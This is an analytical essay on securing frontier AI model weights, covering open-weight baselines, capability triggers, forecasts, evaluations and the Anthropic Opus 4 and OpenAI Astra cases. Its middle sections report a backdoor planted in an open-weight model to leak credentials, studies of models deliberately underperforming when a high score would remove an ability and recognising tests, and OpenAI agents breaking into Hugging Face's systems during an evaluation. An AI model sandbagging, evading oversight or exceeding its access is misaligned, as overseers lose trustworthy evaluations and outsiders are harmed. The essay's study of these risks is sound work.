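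At these lags, a developer that starts building SL3 on the day it releases a model would finish six to 12 months later, when open-weight models may have just caught up. The controls would still protect its next model, but the first would lack them for most of the time it was worth stealing.

The lag does make slow theft less rewarding. Limiting outgoing data to about 130 kilobytes a second would make stealing a two-terabyte model take roughly six months, by which time an open-weight model might be as good. The withdrawn Diffusion Rule also used a six-month threshold. In facilities that had to follow its security guidelines, any connection fast enough to leak the weights within that time was allowed to provide only narrow, carefully reviewed access to the model.

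### Weaker overall, stronger in one field

Models can rank differently on different tasks. CBS News reports Moonshot's claim that Kimi K3 trails the top closed models overall but beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Likewise, a closed model could fall behind the best open-weight model on a general index but remain ahead in one dangerous field.

The measured lags suggest that this could happen regularly. If open-weight models are four months behind in general ability and six to seven months behind in hacking, they have already passed a five-month-old frontier model on the general index but are still one to two months from matching it at hacking. The size of this window is uncertain because the two estimates come from different periods and methods. Even so, an exemption based on a general index would tend to end protection for closed models too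 early.

Testing each dangerous field separately solves most of the problem, but it misses dangers that nobody has thought to test for, which is a reason to require a comfortable margin before relaxing security. Separate testing also makes the baseline less appealing, because the developer needs nearly the same tests as it would for a capability trigger.

### Other reasons to protect the weights

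Weights can reveal a model's design, so a rival company may want them even if a better model is free. The Diffusion Rule's guidelines put advanced weights and proprietary training techniques in the same high-security category. A supporter of the baseline can reply that trade secrets are the owner's concern, and that a company can pay to protect them without being legally required to. That argument is reasonable for ordinary commercial losses, but less convincing if the secrets would help a hostile state build a more dangerous model.

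Further training creates a harder problem. A large model that has finished pre-training but not reinforcement learning might score below GLM-5.3, then overtake it after two more months of training. Because the Code compares individual versions, a developer could argue that the unfinished checkpoint is exempt even though the finished model won't be.

A thief could also spend those two months training an open-weight model, so a fair comparison gives the stolen model and the open-weight model equal further training. A developer can estimate the difference by fine-tuning both with the same budget. For a checkpoint from an ongoing run, it is simpler to assume that the thief will finish the run and to compare the planned final model with the open-weight one.

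The baseline also covers only copying, while weight security includes preventing changes to the weights. Help Net Security reports that researchers at ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to plant a hidden instruction in one of Alibaba's open-weight models. A particular trigger caused the model to leak a software project's credentials. If an intruder did this to the weights behind a company's online service, the company's customers would be at risk even if better models were available for free. An exempt model therefore still needs protection from tampering as long as people rely on it.

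### A baseline that other companies set

When one company releases a model's weights openly, it can lower the required security for every weaker closed model. As worded, the EU exemption doesn't require the owner to have published the weights. If someone stole a frontier model and posted it online, the Code's duty to protect that model would end, and other companies' weaker models could become exempt too.

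Anthropic's 2023 policy would not have allowed open-weight models to serve as a baseline, because the company refused to count dangerous information that competitors' language models had made more available. That refusal makes sense for a competitor's closed model, which its owner can still restrict or withdraw, but it is harder to defend for an open-weight model, since copies will remain available whatever Anthropic does. Strong protection for a model inferior to an open-weight one would cost money without preventing much misuse, although a company might still keep it to avoid weakening an industry norm.

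The baseline can also stop rising. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, according to CBS News. Amodei publicly disagreed with their claim that such models make it easier to develop safeguards. For now, US policy seems to favour more releases. Tech Brew reported in August that the government's voluntary review framework apparently leaves out open-weight models. If governments restricted open-weight releases, or the leading Chinese companies kept their best models private, open models' lag behind closed ones would grow by a month for every month that closed models kept improving at the same pace.

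NTIA wrote in 2024 that the abilities of closed models were good indicators of what open-weight models might do later. Such forecasts help in preparing defences, but a developer that relaxes security because it expects a comparable open-weight model to be released will leave its own model exposed if that doesn't happen. The exemption should therefore depend on a model that people can already download.

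### Using the baseline before a training run

A developer that uses the baseline to plan a run has to predict which open-weight models will exist when the run finishes. Suppose a smaller company expects its next model to score 5 points above today's best open-weight model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the run will take six months. If open-weight models improve by 15 points a year, the best one will gain 7.5 points in that time, and the company's model will end up 2.5 points below it. If no stronger open-weight model appears, the company's model will be 5 points above the baseline, and the company may need another six to 12 months to build SL3.

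The baseline changes little for companies at the frontier at this stage, because they intend each new model to be far better than anything people can download. Their unreleased models may be ahead by more than the published lags. The companies would benefit mainly later, when they could move old models out of their most expensive facilities to make room for new ones.

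## Capability forecasts and evaluations as triggers

A company at the frontier expects its next model to be far better than anything people can download, so it has to judge what a thief could do with it. A capability trigger bases weight security on this judgement. It tracks the danger more closely than any measure of compute, but developers can test abilities properly only when a model is nearly finished, and by then its checkpoints have been worth stealing for months. To get an answer sooner, developers forecast abilities before a training run and test checkpoints during it.

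### From a threat to a security requirement

To set a capability trigger, a developer starts with a threat model, which describes who could cause harm and how an AI model would help them. For example, a few people with science degrees might want to make a known biological weapon but lack the laboratory skills, and a model could coach them through the work. The developer then derives a capability threshold from the threat model. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

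Nobody can directly test a model's ability to help someone make a weapon without making one, so the developer needs a substitute, such as questions about failed laboratory procedures or a trial in which novices do harmless experiments with the model's help. The developer then chooses a warning level, a score below the one it would expect from a model that had crossed the capability threshold. Finally, it specifies the security measures that must follow if a model reaches the warning level.

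The warning level has to allow for chance as well as for further training. If a model answers 30% of 50 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

30% ± 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 17% to 43%.

A developer that considers a score of 40% dangerous can't rule out that the model's true score is already that high. With 500 questions, the margin of error shrinks to about 4 points, but the few experts who can write good questions about weapons work would need a long time to write hundreds of them.

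The security measures that a trigger requires can be specific. In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for its ASL-3 controls. Staff would get only temporary access to weights, with a colleague's approval, and their computers would run only approved software. The company would also plant fake model weights to catch intruders.

The threat model also determines which thieves the developer tries to stop. Anthropic gave this reason for its 2025 decision to exclude many insiders from the thieves ASL-3 is meant to stop. Its biological threat model involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and it thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's refusals, than through theft. For automated AI research, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI itself. The biological argument is weakened by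 the fact that one insider who posted the weights online would also give large numbers of people a model without safeguards.

### Which ability calls for which security

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* assigns a RAND security level to each capability. The table compares both with Anthropic's July 2026 policy.

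| Framework | Ability | Weight security | When it is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: helps novices create known biological or chemical threats, or automates cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets | OpenAI's own "High" standard, with no RAND level | Once OpenAI judges that a model has reached High |
| OpenAI | Critical: helps experts create new, highly dangerous biological threats, attacks many hardened systems unaided, or fully automates AI research | A "Critical" standard, which the framework leaves for later | During development, which OpenAI must halt until it has specified the standard |
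| Google DeepMind | Gives significant help with mass-casualty weapons or high-impact cyberattacks | About SL2 | Response plan after a warning test fires; no fixed deadline for the controls |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially accelerates AI development | About SL3 | Same |
| Google DeepMind | Fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | About SL4 | Same |
| Anthropic | Helps people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 | Already in place; Anthropic promises to maintain or improve it |
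| Anthropic | Replaces scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons | At least ASL-3; roughly SL4 recommended for the whole industry | No date for SL4 |
| Anthropic | Fully automates or dramatically accelerates AI research | Research projects on stronger security; roughly SL4 recommended for the whole industry | No date for SL4 |

The companies disagree on how much security a given danger requires. For models that could help with biological weapons, Google DeepMind recommends the level that RAND designed to stop individual professional hackers, while Anthropic aims to stop most non-state attackers. OpenAI uses its own standard, which outsiders can't easily rank against the other two. In August, Constantin (2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*) reported that the company is rewriting its framework, so OpenAI's rows may soon be out of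 date.

Anthropic defines its threshold for new weapons by imagining a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes, trying to develop a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19. Without AI, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can do that specialist's job. Such a team could also afford a serious attempt to steal the model's weights, so Anthropic thinks the weights would probably need security roughly in line with SL4.

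But Anthropic says it cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally and unconditionally". For new weapons, it promises at least its ASL-3 protections, extended to more uses of its models. For automated AI research, it promises to fund and complete ambitious research on stopping the world's best-resourced attackers. It had launched those projects by April 2026, according to its record of policy updates. Because a research project does not set a security level, Anthropic has a threshold for each of these two abilities but no binding level of protection.

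Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which announced the February 2026 rewrite, gives the company's reasons. Anthropic had managed ASL-3 on its own at reasonable cost, but feared that the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. As an example, it cited RAND's 2024 statement that SL5 was not yet possible. RAND's statement is a better argument against promising SL5 than against promising SL4, the level Anthropic recommends.

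### Forecasting from smaller models

Before a large training run, a developer can fit a scaling law to small models and extend it to the planned size. This works well for loss, or prediction error. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had successfully predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute.

Dangerous abilities are harder to forecast because they may appear abruptly even when a model improves smoothly. Suppose an attack has ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that completes each step 80% of the time succeeds in 11% of attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds in 35%, and at 95% in 60%. A developer that measured only complete attacks by its small models would see almost no successes until shortly before the ability became useful. Scoring each step separately gives an earlier signal, provided the developer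 knows the steps.

OpenAI has published an unusually long record of its models' losses and the abilities that came with them. It measures log-perplexity, or average loss per token, on code from its internal codebase that the models haven't trained on. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better. Below 0.80, OpenAI saw sharp jumps in cybersecurity and mathematics, and at about 0.76 its models began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

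Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as saying that he doesn't know what those abilities will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

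This kind of forecast is useful for weight security because a team that guards the weights needs to know only that the next model will probably be dangerous in some way. It doesn't need to know whether the model will be good at biology, as a team designing safeguards against biological misuse would. If a developer expects a planned run to reach 0.70, it could prepare stronger security for that run without knowing which danger will appear first.

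The same number would work badly as a common threshold for several companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170, the first has a loss of 0.77 per token, while the second has a loss of 0.59 and appears to be well past the 0.68 to 0.70 window. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, but companies would still need to use the same test text.

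Forecasts of test scores have had mixed results. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI predicted scores for models with ten times as much compute as those he used to fit his forecasts. His average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on a large collection of reasoning tasks and 18 points for single tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho found that performance on specific tasks followed a predictable trend in only 39% of the cases they examined.

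A security trigger usually depends on a few specific abilities, so Owen's 18-point error is the more relevant figure. If a developer considers a score of 60% dangerous and its forecasts are typically off by 18 points, it should start building protection when it forecasts 42%. Even that is not very cautious, since some errors will be larger than average.

### Forecasting from general ability

A developer can also forecast a model's general ability first and then convert it into a score on a particular task. Scores often follow an S-shaped curve,

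*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*k*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>),

where *p* is the success rate, *θ* is general ability, *b* is the ability at which models succeed half the time, and *k* is how steeply success rises. Suppose that *b* is 160 points on a capability index and *k* is 0.2. A current model at 150 succeeds 12% of the time. If the developer expects its next model to reach 158, it should expect a success rate of 40%. If that forecast is off by just 3 points on the index, the real rate will be anywhere from 27% to 55%. The steep middle of the curve, where a forecast matters most, is also where small errors do the most damage.

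*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) used this approach to predict that the best AI agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, by the start of 2026. The best result a developer had reported by then was 80.9%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A 6-point error over about a year is good, but SWE-bench Verified is a popular benchmark with many past results to forecast from, and few tests of weapons-related skills have such a history.

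Experts have made much larger errors on biology. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that most of the experts it surveyed didn't expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. In a comparison the institute commissioned, OpenAI's o3 already matched such a team. A security team that relied on the virology forecast would have planned to be ready at least five years late, whereas the SWE-bench forecast was too high and would at worst have led to some early spending on security.

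Magic, a small American company that develops coding models, used a much cheaper early warning. In its *AGI Readiness Policy* (2024), it promised to start a full programme of dangerous-capability tests once one of its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. If the tests weren't ready by then, it would stop developing the model. A small company can run such a benchmark after every training run and doesn't need experts in biology or hacking until its models are generally strong.

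This triggers testing rather than security measures, so it comes one step earlier in the process. Its main weakness is the assumption that a model won't be dangerous in any field before it is good at competitive programming. A model trained mainly on biological data could easily be an exception. LiveCodeBench also adds new problems regularly, so a score of 50% doesn't mean the same thing from one year to the next unless the company keeps using the same set of problems. Such proxies also become outdated quickly. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported a score of 65.9% for R1, which anyone could download.

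### Testing a checkpoint

Once a run has started, the developer can copy a checkpoint, fine-tune the copy to follow instructions and use tools, train it further on tasks related to the danger, and then test it. The main run can continue in the meantime.

Evaluating a model takes little compute but a lot of staff time. Anthropic's early policy called for spending 1% of a run's compute on elicitation, which would be 18 hours on the whole cluster in the earlier example of 30,000 chips running for 75 days. In 2024, Anthropic replaced that figure with a standard of matching the effort of a realistic attacker. If a full assessment takes a month and starts from a checkpoint saved on day 30, the results arrive on day 60, when the model has received twice as much compute as the tested checkpoint.

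Stopping the run would solve that problem, but a month of idle time on 30,000 chips costs about $43 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. A quick test that takes a few days costs less, and the developer can save the month-long assessment for a model that gets a worrying result.

A more serious difficulty is that pre-training no longer determines most of what a model can do. thezvi notes that, by OpenAI's figures, pre-training differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and reasoning. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between the two models and used only a small amount of test data. But if it is roughly right, a developer that gave the pre-trained version of GPT-5.2 a 2023-style fine-tuning would have seen capabilities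 similar to GPT-4's.

A low score from a checkpoint would therefore be informative only if the developer put the copy through a shortened version of the planned reinforcement learning and estimated how much the full version would add.

OpenAI has moved its own checks into this stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before outsiders get access. The company assesses the model together with its safeguards, including the sandboxes (sealed computing environments) that keep it off the internet during training.

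These reviews are mainly about what a model might do by itself. A sandbox that stops a model from reaching the internet also helps protect against theft, because it makes the weights harder to send out. The sandbox does less against an employee who already has access to the checkpoints.

### Weak elicitation

A test measures the model plus whatever the testers did to help it. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much a finished model improves with additions such as better prompts, tools, and programs that let it work through long tasks. Most of the additions matched the effect of a fivefold increase in training compute on the relevant tasks, and some matched that of a 20-fold increase. The fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Testers who leave out one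 of these techniques, as Anthropic's sometimes did in the first year of its policy, can underestimate a model's capabilities by the equivalent of a whole model generation.

Evaluations used to decide weight security need stronger elicitation than those used to decide customer safeguards, because someone with the weights can spend months fine-tuning the model and use techniques that didn't exist when the developer tested it.

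Fine-tuning is the best remedy researchers have found. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning these models on a handful of good answers often restored their full ability without the password. Fine-tuning works less well when nobody has good answers to train on, which may be the case for the most dangerous tasks.

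### Models that recognise tests

In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024), of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, questioned testers' usual assumption that a model tries to do well. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet arithmetic questions and access to a document. When the document stated that the developers would remove the model's arithmetic ability if it scored above 50%, its accuracy was 34%, compared with 99% when high scores had no such consequence. The setup was artificial, and the model had instructions to pursue a goal that required mathematics, but a security trigger also attaches unwelcome consequences to a high score.

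A model can underperform only on tests if it can recognise them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models distinguish test transcripts from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. The result predates the current models by more than a year, and Pachocki expects awareness of tests to increase further as loss falls. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes and that relevant abilities may change suddenly with scale.

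Outside checks can miss deliberate underperformance. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained models to underperform on purpose, and another team couldn't reliably identify them. Prompting the models differently didn't reliably reveal what they could do. Further training did, even with only one correct demonstration, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that hadn't been trained to underperform, so an improvement didn't prove deliberate underperformance.

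For weight security, it hardly matters whether the model was hiding an ability or had never learned to use it. A thief can do the same fine-tuning, so the developer should base its protection on the higher score in either case. Fine-tuning before every important test therefore deals with both weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance.

### Saturated tests and the zone of ambiguity

A test can't distinguish a model that answers nearly every question correctly from a better one. Dangerous-capability tests are reaching this point while it is still unclear whether the danger is real. In SecureBio's *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, and o3 scored 44%. A developer could take this as proof that o3 could teach a novice to handle viruses, or object that answering questions is much easier than coaching someone through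 repeated cell culture failures.

Anthropic calls the resulting position a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests aren't enough to argue strongly that the risk is high. The company had expected that crossing a threshold would be a clear moment at which it could present evidence to governments and competitors. Instead, as its models approached the thresholds, its staff often couldn't tell whether the models had crossed them.

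To get better evidence, Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, which its researchers and others reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). From June to August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. The results favoured neither side of the argument:

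| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core series of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The first row's percentages represent four of 77 people in the AI group and five of 76 in the other group, so one more success in the AI group would have made them nearly equal. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. After pooling the data, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest reduction and more than a doubling.

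The trial is reasonable evidence that the models of mid-2025, despite their high test scores, didn't give these particular novices the skills of a virologist. A developer might find that reassuring, but it doesn't show that stolen weights were harmless. The participants used the models as they came and had limited time, while a thief could fine-tune a model for the purpose and keep trying.

The larger problem is that trials like this are too slow to serve as the trigger. The paper appeared in February 2026, about eight months after the trial began, and by then developers had released stronger models. At 15 points a year, the best models gain 10 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in eight months. A developer that waited for the published result before starting on SL3 would have finished 14 to 20 months after the trial began, and would have been protecting a different generation of models.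 Such trials can still correct how developers interpret their quick tests, by showing what a given score means for laboratory work.

Anthropic responded to the ambiguity by applying the safeguards anyway, which is the right default for weights. But it found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for others to act, and cited this as one reason for rewriting its policy. In effect, the ambiguity led the company to take more care with the thresholds it was approaching, but also made it less willing to bind itself at the higher ones.

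The same ambiguity now affects assessments of automated AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold in that field, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It chose to publish a sabotage risk report for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, so that the reports no longer depended on deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold. A weight-security rule could similarly apply to any model clearly stronger than a specified earlier one.

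### Who judges the result

This discretion matters because the company exercising it also pays for the security and wants to release the model. Fixed tests limit that discretion, but Anthropic gave them up in 2024. It argued that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Relying on arguments from staff instead lets them use better evidence, but also give less weight to results they don't like.

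Developers can also change the thresholds. Anthropic revised its definition of automated AI research in April and July 2026 and its definition for new weapons in May. Under the July wording, the research threshold isn't met if AI progress is steady or slowing overall, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI's help. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which there might be no reason to expect in such a case. The clarification is sensible, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach, and Anthropic made it while its models were getting close.

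thezvi doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that developers would find hard to game. In thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53 alongside its own policy, and argues that such reports are worth only as much as the good faith behind them. He nonetheless thinks that they have been valuable so far, partly because they often contain things that embarrass the companies.

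Anthropic has some protections against judging itself too kindly. At least 200 employees receive each risk report without redactions, and staff can report violations anonymously. If a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company must examine the full version and publish an assessment. But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. If it wrongly decides that none has, no outside review is required, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can still ask for one.

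Amodei now wants the law to take part of this decision away from companies. Under his proposal, Mathur reports, a developer would have to assess its security risks before training a new frontier model, and government agencies or licensed organisations would do their own tests. Regulators could block training as well as release. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, this power would apply to models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

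An outside tester has less reason to want a low score, but has to use the same saturated tests and half-trained checkpoints. The requirement to assess security before training would do more to prevent theft, because it would force a developer to write down a forecast while there was still time to act on it. Anthropic has voluntarily done something similar by raising the security standard for its next model before pre-training begins. It says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January 2027.

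## What happened when capability triggers were reached

Anthropic and OpenAI have each had to act on a capability trigger before they knew whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because the model might help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI tightened security around GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because of its hacking ability. The companies' own documents show fairly well what each company knew and when, but less about how well the weights were protected in the meantime.

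### Claude Opus 4: a warning from the previous model

The first warning came in February 2025 from tests of an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic concluded that the model was far enough below the threshold for help with weapons to stay under ASL-2, the company's baseline standard, which aims to stop opportunistic thieves. But the model had improved on tasks that stand in for parts of biological weapons work, and Anthropic expected later models to approach the threshold soon. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to give its next top model the stronger protections even if it hadn't determined that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready before they were required, and it expected their first version to have faults that would take time to fix.

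Anthropic trained Opus 4 on web data up to March 2025, so the finished weights were less than 12 weeks old when the model launched on 22 May. The decision therefore came before training finished, though checkpoints worth stealing may already have existed. Anthropic's report doesn't date the individual controls, so outsiders can't tell how long late checkpoints spent under ASL-2 security.

The security work had started much earlier. Anthropic published its planned ASL-3 controls in October 2024, when many were already in place, and activated the standard seven months later. That is close to the fast end of the six to 12 months that RAND gives for reaching SL3. If Anthropic had started from nothing when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would have finished in late August even on RAND's fastest schedule, three months after Opus 4 launched.

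### Activation without a finding

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, it still didn't know whether the model needed ASL-3. Opus 4 clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and behaved more worryingly in sessions with expert testers. Some outside testers reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. These results did not establish that the model could significantly help a novice make a weapon.

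Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, so it didn't need proof that the model was above it. A footnote in the May 2025 policy anticipated a long period in which Anthropic could not show that models were close to a threshold but also could not rule out the risk. The company also had to check whether Opus 4 needed the still stricter ASL-4 protections, and determined that it did not.

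The rule distinguished between models. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same generation, under ASL-2 because its gains on the weapons tests were smaller.

Anthropic said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models appeared nine months after the launch, and its results were inconclusive. If Anthropic had waited for proof before strengthening its security, Opus 4 would probably have stayed under ASL-2 for most of the time the model was worth stealing.

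### What the security standard covered

ASL-3 required Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers who might try to steal its weights, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The standard excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups with state-like resources. Anthropic reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't make the excluded attackers much more dangerous.

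The company added more than 100 controls. As it had planned in 2024, it made access to weights temporary and subject to a colleague's approval, and it blocked unapproved software. Anyone requesting access also had to use a physical security key and give a reason. Changes to sensitive code needed cryptographic signatures and sometimes extra reviews, and Claude helped check routine changes.

Anthropic regarded its limits on outgoing data, which resemble those in RAND's SL4, as the most experimental control. The limits were preliminary at launch, and Anthropic expected to lower them over time until even an intruder with wide control of its systems would have great difficulty removing the weights unnoticed. To set them, the company had already had to learn how data was leaving its systems, which it said improved its ability to detect attacks.

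The standard was in force, but parts of the work were unfinished. Security and related jobs accounted for 5.2% of employees, just above the bottom of the 5–10% range Anthropic had expected to need. The company was also still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design and suggested important improvements, but a design review can't show whether exceptions leave a way around the controls.

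### The amendment of 14 May

Eight days before the launch, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude two groups from the standard: all insiders working for a state, and anyone else who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic describes this as a "minor revision" in its log of policy updates.

Anthropic mainly argued that its threat models depended little on theft. For biological weapons, it added that so few employees could steal the weights that they would not affect the risk much.

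The claim about numbers is hard to assess because Anthropic didn't say how many people had this access or could request it, and its policy doesn't define "systems that process model weights". Anthropic's researchers work with models every day, so the group could include a large share of the technical staff.

The controls were probably better than the amended standard required. An engineer with access still needed a second person's approval, and Anthropic promised to keep improving its defences against sophisticated insiders. But if those defences were already good enough, the company had little reason to exclude such insiders from the standard. Perhaps it could have shown that it hindered them, but not that it was "highly protected" against them while exceptions remained. Anthropic hasn't said whether it would have met the old wording.

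The new wording also leaves unclear whether Anthropic must stop a corporate spy who bribes an engineer with access to the weights. The policy lists corporate espionage teams among the attackers that Anthropic must stop, but excludes the engineer. When the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive decides what it means.

Critics objected mainly to the timing, since Anthropic had relaxed the standard just before having to meet it. The policy's procedures allowed this if the board approved the change and the company published it before it took effect. They contained no safeguard against relaxing a standard once the company knew which model would have to meet it. If relaxations had applied only to models whose training started after the change, Opus 4 would have had to meet the earlier standard.

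*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post from the newsletter Obsolete, makes the broader complaint that Anthropic released a model it classified as risky without meeting requirements it had previously promised. On 31 March 2025, for example, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It argued that dangerous capabilities don't come in neat groups, so the commitment added needless complexity. One reader of the post asked whether Anthropic had technically broken its original promise or only changed it. The answer matters for judging the company's honesty, but matters less to anyone who had counted on the tests being ready.

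### OpenAI's "High" models and the missing standard

OpenAI had also used precautionary designations before Astra. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model with High capabilities to have suitable security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. In June 2025, as its models approached High in biology, the company described how it was strengthening both. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a Bloomberg news item from December, that the company was by then assuming new models could pose a High risk. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and it later put GPT-5.6 Sol at the same level.

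The framework was much less complete for the Critical level, because it left that level's security standard for later. It required development to halt until that standard was set, which protected against continuing without a plan, but in April 2025 the security team had no published Critical standard to build towards.

### Astra, from July to September 2026

OpenAI first paused work that summer because its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation in July. Astra was not involved in the break-in. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, including some of Astra's training. So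 not all of OpenAI's pauses that summer are evidence that the capability trigger worked.

The evidence about Astra came from a few days of tests in early August. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, and it published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused all internal activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

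Astra's development was already far advanced at the time of the finding, since OpenAI began releasing it four weeks later, on 3 September. The weights had to exist before they could be tested. A thief who copied them in July would have got a model that OpenAI later classed as Critical, and would have had to defeat only the security in place before the finding.

On 18 August, many of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to move to more secure environments. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. It held back its largest reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, until 28 August. It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, 25 days after announcing that it couldn't rule this out.

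OpenAI used that time to get better evidence. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can mean that a model has seen the answers, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser when someone opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system.

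OpenAI measured these abilities in the version with special access for trusted cyber defenders, which is closer to what a thief would have than the version it planned for ordinary users.

### How much notice each company had

Anthropic had about three months' notice before launch from its early warning, and seven from its published plans. OpenAI had a similar opportunity to prepare. Its first High cyber model came in February, six months before the finding in August, and six months is RAND's fastest schedule for SL3. A company could treat a High designation as a signal to build Critical security for its next model. OpenAI may have done some of this privately, but it was still implementing stricter controls when Astra's test results arrived.

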